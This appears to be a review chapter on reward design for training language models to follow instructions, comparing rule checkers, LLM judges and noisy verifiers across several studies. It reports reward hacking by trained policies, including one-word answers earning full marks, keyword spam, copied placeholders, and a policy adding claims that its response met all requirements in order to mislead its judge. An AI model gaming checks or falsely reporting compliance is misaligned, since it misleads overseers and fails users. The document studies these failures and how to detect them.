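To counter this, the researchers also trained the model on judging examples with known labels and penalised yes verdicts on answers that had failed overall. In runs of 100 steps, these measures brought the score to 75.6. Adding recent answers from the policy to the judging examples raised it to 76.3, and taking eight votes per question instead of three raised it to 77.0. The gain is still small compared with the 8.5 points from the separate 20B judge, although the runs with that judge were twice as long.

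### Rules, a judge, or both

Peng and colleagues also kept the prompts and the starting policy fixed while changing the reward. Their comparison includes the rules-only and soft-only runs from the previous section and several others. They separately tested some of the verifiers on pairs of answers in which the worse one violated only hard constraints or only soft ones. The first two columns of numbers show how often these verifiers picked the better answer, and the rest show the trained policy's scores.

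| Reward | Hard pairs | Soft pairs | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Rules, hard constraints only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| QwQ-32B, soft constraints only | – | – | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| QwQ-32B, all constraints | 31.5 | 48.1 | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Rules and QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 48.1 | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
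| Rules and Qwen2.5-72B | – | – | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

A verifier can have an accuracy below 50% without doing worse than chance, because it can give two answers the same verdict, and such ties presumably count as misses.

The most accurate verifier combined rules with QwQ-32B, and the policy trained with it scored best on two of the three benchmarks. The other two verifiers tested did not follow this pattern. Rules alone were right on 48.6% of all pairs and QwQ-32B alone on 37.4%, yet the policy trained with QwQ-32B alone did far better on every benchmark.

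The mix of constraints explains much of this. Most of the pairs tested hard constraints, whereas about 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft. Weighting the results by the training mix would put the judge's accuracy at about 44% and the rules' at only 24%. A verifier's accuracy is informative only if the test contains the same kinds of constraint as the training data, in similar proportions.

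The policy trained with the judge scored 7 points higher on IFEval than the one trained with the rules. This result is harder to explain, because IFEval contains only hard constraints, on which the judge was about half as accurate as the rules. The rules may have given the policy too little to learn from. Some prompts probably contain no hard constraint, and on those a rules-only reward gives every answer the same score. Peng and colleagues also found that the rules-only reward started low and grew little during training.

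The cleanest comparison in the table replaces QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge of soft constraints and keeps the rules unchanged. Qwen2.5-72B judged 45.3% of soft pairs correctly, only 2.8 points below QwQ-32B. The policy trained with it scored 7.6 points lower on IFEval but only 1 point lower on CFBench, so the loss was mainly on constraints that the judge didn't check.

Peng and colleagues suggest that a judge needs step-by-step reasoning to check all the soft constraints in one pass. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model and Qwen2.5-72B is not, which explains why Qwen2.5-72B gave worse rewards, but not why the model trained on them did worse on hard constraints. Since the reward averages the verdicts of the rules and the judge, an unreliable judge may also have diluted the signal from the rules. Peng and colleagues report only one score per reward, so some of the gap could be variation between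 runs.

Peng and colleagues then trained a smaller judge. They started with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and taught it to imitate about 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts. Before this training, using the small model as the judge alongside the rules produced a policy that scored 77.1 on IFEval and 62.0 on FollowBench. After it, the policy scored 80.0 and 68.8, though its CFBench score was slightly lower, at 70 instead of 72. The policy trained with QwQ-32B as the judge scored 84.5 on IFEval and 68.6 on FollowBench. They didn't report the small judge's accuracy before and after its training, so the size of the improvement in J is unknown.

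### Training a judge on human verdicts

He and colleagues report those missing agreement figures but give less information about the trained policies. In their method, a language model trained on experts' examples writes a checklist for each prompt, and a second model, trained on human verdicts, judges the answer against every item. The policy, Llama 4 Maverick, gets a reward of 1 only if its answer passes every item.

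The judge was also a version of Llama 4 Maverick. It was first trained to imitate annotators' verdicts and reasons on about 5,000 prompts, then trained by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more. In the 2025 preprint, its F1 score against human labels rose from 0.515 with prompting alone to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723.

The policy's 6.7-point gain on AdvancedIF came from training with the improved judge. The preprint gives no benchmark score for a policy trained with the judge that was only prompted. Its evidence that the improved judge helped is qualitative, based on the observation that the prompted judge was easier to exploit. In the published example, the user asks for a party invitation with exactly five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the improved judge writes a normal invitation. The policy trained with the prompted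 judge writes one, then counts its exclamation marks, announces a revision and rewrites the invitation repeatedly.

In early runs, the policy misled the judge by adding remarks such as a claim that its response met all the requirements. He and colleagues added two items to every checklist, asking whether the response was free of such material and whether it was complete. When they removed these items, the policy returned to writing self-assessments and overlong answers, even with the improved judge. The fix therefore depended partly on what the reward checked, as well as on how accurately it checked.

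They also kept the judge the same and changed how the reward combined its verdicts. The all-or-nothing reward averaged 58.1 and partial credit averaged 53.6. They report an average of 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two, but the three category scores they list for it average 52.8. With either figure, the difference between the best and worst formulas was around 5 points, not much smaller than the whole gain from training.

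### The same error rate with different patterns

Researchers can control the errors more tightly in programming, because running a program's tests gives a correct verdict that they can then corrupt. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) did this with 374 short Python problems, in the experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe. Each problem has three tests, and the reward was the share of tests passed, like a checklist with three items. The policy wrote 16 answers per problem, and the researchers flipped test results with a probability of 10% in four patterns. The table shows the best score on 90 held-out problems, as a percentage of the maximum reward.

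| What the researchers flipped | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| Every result in a group of answers | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| Every result for one answer | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Individual test results | 85.4 | 87.5 |

A single test verdict has a J of 0.8 in all four patterns, but flipping verdicts separately for each answer did much more harm than flipping them for a whole group. Several of these settings had only one or two runs, though the order is similar for both models.

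Flipping whole groups does so little harm because of how GRPO computes advantages. If every reward in a group is reversed, every advantage keeps its size but changes sign. When this happens to one group in ten, that group pushes the policy in the opposite direction from the other nine, which leaves 80% of the normal update on average. Flipping individual answers distorts the comparisons within most groups and also increases the spread of rewards, which GRPO divides by. In the pass-or-fail case with 90% of answers correct, the theory of random errors predicts an expected update of only 62% of its normal size.

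Plesner and colleagues then varied the rate of whole-group flips, with three to six runs of Qwen3-8B per setting. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the loss was less than 1 point at rates up to 20%, 2.0 points at 30% and 8.4 points at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the small losses may be underestimates.

They also tried to compare false positives with false negatives by giving them different rates, but their own analysis shows that the design can't separate the two. For each group of answers, the experiment made one random decision about false positives and another about false negatives. If only one of these errors occurs, every answer gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. If both occur, the rewards are fully reversed. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the learning signal essentially unchanged.

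Real judges, which predicted the test results instead of running the tests, did more damage than most of the artificial noise. The policy did much worse with a 4-billion-parameter judge than with a 30-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, its performance peaked after about 40 steps and then declined while the reward from the judge kept rising, whereas it stayed close to its peak with the larger one. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. But Plesner and colleagues measured each judge only on answers from the policy it had trained, so the worse policy could partly explain the difference in precision.

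### How far results from code carry over

The finding about error patterns should apply to instruction following, because it results from how GRPO compares answers within a group. The tolerable error rates are much less likely to transfer. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors every time a problem came up, so the errors tended to cancel out over repeated passes through the data. A judge that scores "formal" as if it meant "long" will probably make the same mistake every time, so the policy can learn to write long answers. Their held-out problems were also of the same kind as the training problems, so the experiment doesn't test the strong claim.

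Findings about verifiers that wrongly reject good answers may be the safest to generalise. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes mathematics training in which a formal proof checker verifies the policy's most frequent answers. The share of correct answers that the checker recognised varied widely between settings, but the trained policies ended with similar accuracy. The paper attributes this to the checker's high precision. Because precision was high in every setting, the comparison shows that missing correct answers did little harm, but it can't show how much harm lower precision would have done.

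The effect of accepting wrong answers depends more on the starting model. Egashira and colleagues repeated their arithmetic experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Random errors and systematic false negatives again only delayed learning. Accepting any answer that contained the word "python" had no effect, because the model never wrote the word. But accepting near misses, which had only stalled the base models, now made training collapse at every tolerance except the smallest. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to make it more accurate. Instruction-following training also usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions, and a lenient judge of tone or style may accept similar near misses.

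## When an accurate reward checks too little

A program that counts words rarely makes a mistake, but accuracy isn't enough to make a policy better at following instructions of every kind. When several groups trained policies only with rule checkers, the policies became much better at following new hard constraints but often stopped giving useful answers.

### New constraints and worse answers

Pyatkin and colleagues trained policies on their 29 new types of constraint, called IFTrain, together with IFEval's 25 types. They attached the constraints at random to between 60,000 and 100,000 ordinary requests, leaving out contradictory combinations. The reward adds up the constraints that an answer meets. IFTrain and IFBench aren't completely separate, because both include an almost identically worded constraint to place a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence.

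All of these experiments used accurate checkers to supply the rewards, so the differences between runs came mainly from other factors. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training on up to three, even though IFBench prompts have at most two. Training on more types of constraints and a wider range of values also helped. For example, a policy trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on both ranges. The starting model mattered too. Base models trained to reason before answering reached 46.6 to 54.1 on IFBench, while instruction-tuned models reached 44.6 to 45.9.

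Zeng and colleagues saw little benefit from putting more constraints in each prompt. This may be because their reward was all-or-nothing, whereas a reward that sums over constraints still gives credit for the ones an answer meets.

The table shows how the quality of general answers, measured by AlpacaEval, changed when Pyatkin and colleagues trained a version of Tulu 3 8B.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
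|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rule checkers | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rule checkers and preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Trained with rule checkers alone, the policy gained 19 points on IFBench and lost 12 on AlpacaEval. GPT-4.1 also rated how well answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts handled the request, ignoring the constraint, and rated the starting policy higher than the trained one on both. In one example, a user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and the constraints include a minimum of 972 words and several keywords. The trained policy repeats the keywords in bold over and over and never mentions the price.

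To correct this, the researchers added a preference model. If $V$ is the reward from the rule checkers and $S$ is the preference model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is close to the preference model's average score. If a request has one constraint, worth one point, an answer that meets it earns 2 when the model scores it above 7 and 0.5 otherwise. An answer that breaks the constraint earns 0, however good it is.

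The preference model prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19 points to less than 5. Shorter training may account for part of that drop. This run had 1,100 steps and 8 answers per prompt, while standard runs had about 2,000 steps and 16 answers per prompt.

### Five policies that met more constraints and answered worse

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues repeated the rule-only training with five policies: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and Tulu 3 8B. They used 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints from IFEval and IFTrain. The reward was the share of constraints met. After training, they had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each policy's IFBench answers from 1 to 10 on how well they dealt with the request.

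Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, but answer quality fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable because a rule such as using no word twice makes most answers worse. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the policy already met the constraints before training. One of these prompts asks the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The starting policy met the constraint with a three-sentence explanation, while the trained policy answered only "config".

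Yoon and colleagues then tested the policies on three benchmarks that grade answers against lists of criteria: AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, whose instructions combine constraints through conditions and sequences of steps. The policies trained with rule checkers improved on the starting policy in only 14 of 45 comparisons (nine measures for each of five policies). The table gives the average change in points for six of the measures, next to the results of CALIF, the researchers' corrected reward.

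| Measure | Rule checkers | CALIF |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, all criteria met | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| ComplexBench, choice of words | −4.3 | +1.9 |
| ComplexBench, meaning | −3.9 | +2.8 |
| ComplexBench, usefulness and factual accuracy | −6.3 | −0.1 |
| ComplexBench, format and length | +2.6 | +1.0 |

With rule checkers, four of the five policies improved on format and length, the category closest to the training constraints. None improved on choice of words, meaning or usefulness. Similarly, *MDP-GRPO* (2026) reports large gains on format, punctuation and length after training with rule-checked rewards, but limited gains on constraints that depend on knowledge, such as writing in a particular language.

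The damage also depended on the policy. The two policies that reasoned before answering improved in 9 of 18 comparisons, while the other three improved in 5 of 27. The researchers repeated each evaluation three times, but this doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

The publicly released OLMo 3 models show the same combination. In each of three pairs of checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, the later checkpoint met more of IFBench's constraints but gave worse answers. This is weaker evidence about the reward, because the reinforcement learning also included other tasks that could have contributed.

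Large models can have this problem too. On one request without a constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00, although the answer met the constraint.

### A correction based on likelihood

CALIF adds a rough check on whether the answer fits the request. It starts from Bayes' rule. If $x$ is the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ the answer, then

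$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor is the probability that the answer meets the constraints, which the rule checkers measure. The second is the probability of the answer given the request alone, which a rule-only reward leaves out. This second probability is very low when, for example, someone wants a function explained and the answer is "Config".

The method works as follows:

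1. Before training, the starting policy writes one answer to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone.
2. A frozen copy of that policy calculates the average log-probability per token of both answers, given only the request. The answer written with the constraints sets a lower bound, and the answer written without them sets an upper bound.
3. During training, the frozen copy calculates the same average for every new answer.
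4. An answer between the bounds earns the share of constraints it meets, plus a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one. Below the lower bound, it earns the share without the bonus. Above the upper bound, it earns nothing.

If the lower bound turns out to be higher than the upper one, no answer can earn the bonus.

GRPO can give a bonus of 0.1 as much influence as a reward of 1. Suppose all eight answers in a group meet every constraint and four of them also earn the bonus. The rewards are then 1.1 and 1, and the advantages are +1 and −1, just as if four answers had passed and four had failed. The bonus therefore has the most influence once the policy has learned to meet the constraints, when rule checkers alone would give it nothing more to learn.

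The upper bound prevents a different shortcut, in which a policy makes its answers more probable by repeating itself. This works because each repetition is easy to predict. Yoon and colleagues tested the parts of the method with Qwen3-1.7B.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Answer quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Rule checkers | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
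| Rule checkers and likelihood, no bounds | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, the answers became very short. With no bounds, they became long and repetitive. Only the full method improved constraint satisfaction without lowering quality.

Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64 and left answer quality at 4.59, slightly above its starting level. The policies improved in 40 of the 45 comparisons on the rubric benchmarks. But CALIF raised IFBench scores by only about 8 points, compared with 18 for the rule checkers alone.

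These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy matters most. CALIF gives no reward to answers above the upper bound, even if they meet every constraint. It checks constraints less accurately than the rule checkers, yet policies trained with it improved on a much wider range of instructions.

A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't have the same effect. At the setting that restored Qwen3-1.7B's original answer quality, constraint satisfaction rose by less than 1 point. Using a judge to decide which answers earned the bonus worked better. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, Tulu 3 8B scored 5.43 for quality, compared with 5.23 for CALIF, but its constraint satisfaction was about 3 points lower. The judge used the same rating prompt as the evaluation, which may have inflated the quality score.

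### A reward that also judges content

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) includes the content of the answer among the constraints. Each task asks for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline, and attaches constraints to individual sections. A section on the history of the ice hockey world championships might have to use the word "tournament" three times, which a rule can check, and explain how the championships began, which needs a judge. In tasks with an outline, following it counts for 10% of the reward.

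The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in two ways, one of which used IFTrain and its rule checkers. With that training, the median length of answers to held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and 18 by step 390. By the end, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and still earned at least 80% of the maximum reward. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times, the model answered only "China" and received full marks.

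With the LIFT data and reward, the median answer stayed between 389 and about 534 words, and no answer under 30 words earned a high reward.

The judge that made this possible, Gemma-4-31B, was not very accurate. Its F1 score against human labels was 0.73, averaged over met and violated constraints. It accepted 221 of the 227 constraints that people marked as met, but it accepted 45 of the 78 that they marked as violated. That gives a J of about 0.40. The sample was balanced using another judge's verdicts, so J on ordinary answers could differ. The judge was also given only the passage to which each constraint applied, which made the task easier. Its J was only about 0.11 when it was given the full request and the whole document.

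A reward with a fairly poor judge therefore avoided a failure that nearly exact rule checkers produced. It is less certain that judging the content made the difference, because every LIFT task asks for a document, where a long answer is natural, while the IFTrain requests vary widely. Goldstein and colleagues also trained on a version without outlines, whose prompts look more like IFTrain's, and again the answers didn't collapse, but they acknowledge that the topics still differed. A better control would use the LIFT prompts but reward only the constraints that a rule can check.

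The scores after 180 steps, as percentages, show how far each kind of training carried over.

| Benchmark | Before | IFTrain | LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

LIFT training raised the score on its own benchmark by 40 points, but the training reward used the same judge and scoring formula, so some of that gain may come from learning to satisfy that particular judge. On AdvancedIF the gain was only 0.9 points, which is less than the standard error of a single score on that benchmark (about 1.2). Broader coverage prevented the damage in this experiment, but there is little evidence that it made the policy better at following instructions in general.

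A broader reward can also be exploited. He and colleagues found that their policy misled a checklist judge by praising its own answers. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) added a check in which a judge works out what the user wants and decides whether the answer provides it. An answer earns a reward only if it passes this check and all the others, which are a mixture of rules and judged criteria. The researchers measured shortcuts with trap prompts, such as a request for a blog title in the form "<<title>>", where copying the placeholder satisfies a simple rule. The share of trap prompts on which the policy took a shortcut fell from 14.53% to 7.60%, so asking a judge about the user's intent greatly reduced shortcuts but didn't eliminate them.

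### Why the main study found a benefit

Zeng and colleagues also trained with rule checkers alone, but their policies gained an average of 3 to 4 points on CFBench and FollowBench, which include soft constraints. FollowBench scores fell in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. The table compares these two studies with the other rule-only runs.

| Study | Starting policies | Training constraints | Reward | Change in points |
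|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Four, from 3B to 32B | Length and keywords | All-or-nothing | CFBench +3.8, FollowBench +3.3 |
| Peng and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B | Length and keywords | All-or-nothing | CFBench −4 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Five, from 1.7B to 8B | IFEval and IFTrain types | Partial credit | FollowBench −2.3, AdvancedIF −0.7 |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | IFTrain | All-or-nothing | AdvancedIF −1.8, ComplexBench −0.8 |

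The form of the reward can't be the whole explanation, because the policy that shrank its answers to 18 words was trained with an all-or-nothing reward, which might seem safer than partial credit. The starting model can't be the whole explanation either, because Qwen2.5-7B improved in the main study and deteriorated in the LIFT experiment. Its IFEval scores before training were close, at 72.5 and 71.2, so the two groups probably used the same instruction-tuned version. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy is also unlikely to be responsible, since Zeng and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues gave that penalty the same weight. All of this evidence comes from comparing separate studies, so a combination of these factors could still matter.

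The training constraints are a more promising explanation, though nobody has tested it directly. Peng and colleagues, who built the data for the main study, derived their constraints from existing answers. For example, a script measured the length of an answer and turned it into a length constraint. Each request therefore had at least one ordinary answer that met its constraints. IFTrain pairs requests with constraints at random, and the constraints are often artificial, such as putting every word in square brackets or never repeating a word. A model can often comply most easily by writing almost nothing.

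Results from Yoon and colleagues fit this explanation. On IFBench's constraints on individual words, the rule-trained policies' compliance rose most, their quality fell most, and their answers were much shorter. But the rule-only run by Peng and colleagues is evidence against the explanation, because that policy trained on the same natural constraints and still lost 4 points on CFBench. Its prompts also contained soft constraints that the reward didn't check, so the policy may have learned to neglect them. If Zeng and colleagues removed such constraints from their hard-only prompts, that could explain the difference.

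The length of training may matter too. In the LIFT experiment, answers kept getting shorter as rule-only training continued, so stopping earlier would have limited the damage. Zeng and colleagues list 600 steps of 128 prompts, or about 77,000 prompts including repeats, while most of the runs by Yoon and colleagues went through about 381,000. The main study's published training curves stop at around step 140, so it is unclear how long the tested policies had trained. It is also unknown whether more training would have reversed their gains.

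Differences in grading could explain part of the conflict. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored about 9 points lower on FollowBench in Guo and colleagues' tests than in the main study. But these differences affect scores before and after training alike, so they probably don't turn a loss into a gain. The grading criteria may matter more. A thin answer can get full marks on a checklist if it meets every item, but would get a low score if graders rated its quality directly.

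Zeng and colleagues report neither answer lengths nor quality ratings for their hard-only policies. They ran their one writing test, WritingBench, only on HPPT, their refined method. A total collapse in answer quality seems unlikely, because one-word answers would fail most of CFBench's content requirements, but a smaller decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

It is also possible that both groups observed the same process. Rule-only training teaches a policy to meet hard constraints but, to varying degrees, makes the rest of its answers worse, and mixed benchmarks combine the two effects. The gain on hard constraints may outweigh the loss when constraints are natural and training is moderate, raising the total score, but the loss may be larger when constraints are artificial and training is longer. This is conjecture, since the main study gives no scores by constraint type.

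A direct experiment would be to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on both data sets with the same reward and number of steps. An easier first step would be to measure the length and quality of answers from the existing hard-only policies.

### What to watch during training

Constraint satisfaction can keep rising while answers deteriorate, so a developer needs measurements that don't come from the reward.

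Answer length is the easiest warning sign to monitor. Every ten steps, Goldstein and colleagues recorded the median length on held-out prompts and the share of very short answers that earned a high reward. A sudden increase in length is also a warning, as the repetitive answers in the likelihood experiment show. But normal length doesn't guarantee quality. The flower-shop answer was long because the prompt demanded 972 words, but it was useless.

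A judge or human readers should assess how well the answers fulfill the request. They should rate answers to the same prompts from before and after training, without seeing the constraints. The most informative prompts are those where both answers meet the constraints, because any loss of quality there did not come with better compliance. If a judge chooses between two answers, it should see them in both orders. Yoon and colleagues counted a win only when the judge gave the same verdict both times.

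An independent rubric score shows whether the policy is improving on requirements outside its training. AdvancedIF can provide this score if the reward used neither its prompts nor its grader. Trap prompts like those of Guo and colleagues can reveal specific shortcuts, such as copied placeholders, empty list entries and meaningless repetition. They must stay out of the reward, because the policy could otherwise learn to avoid the traps while finding other shortcuts.

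These measurements should also guide the choice of checkpoint. Peng and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best IFEval score, but "China" and "config" would both have passed a test like IFEval.
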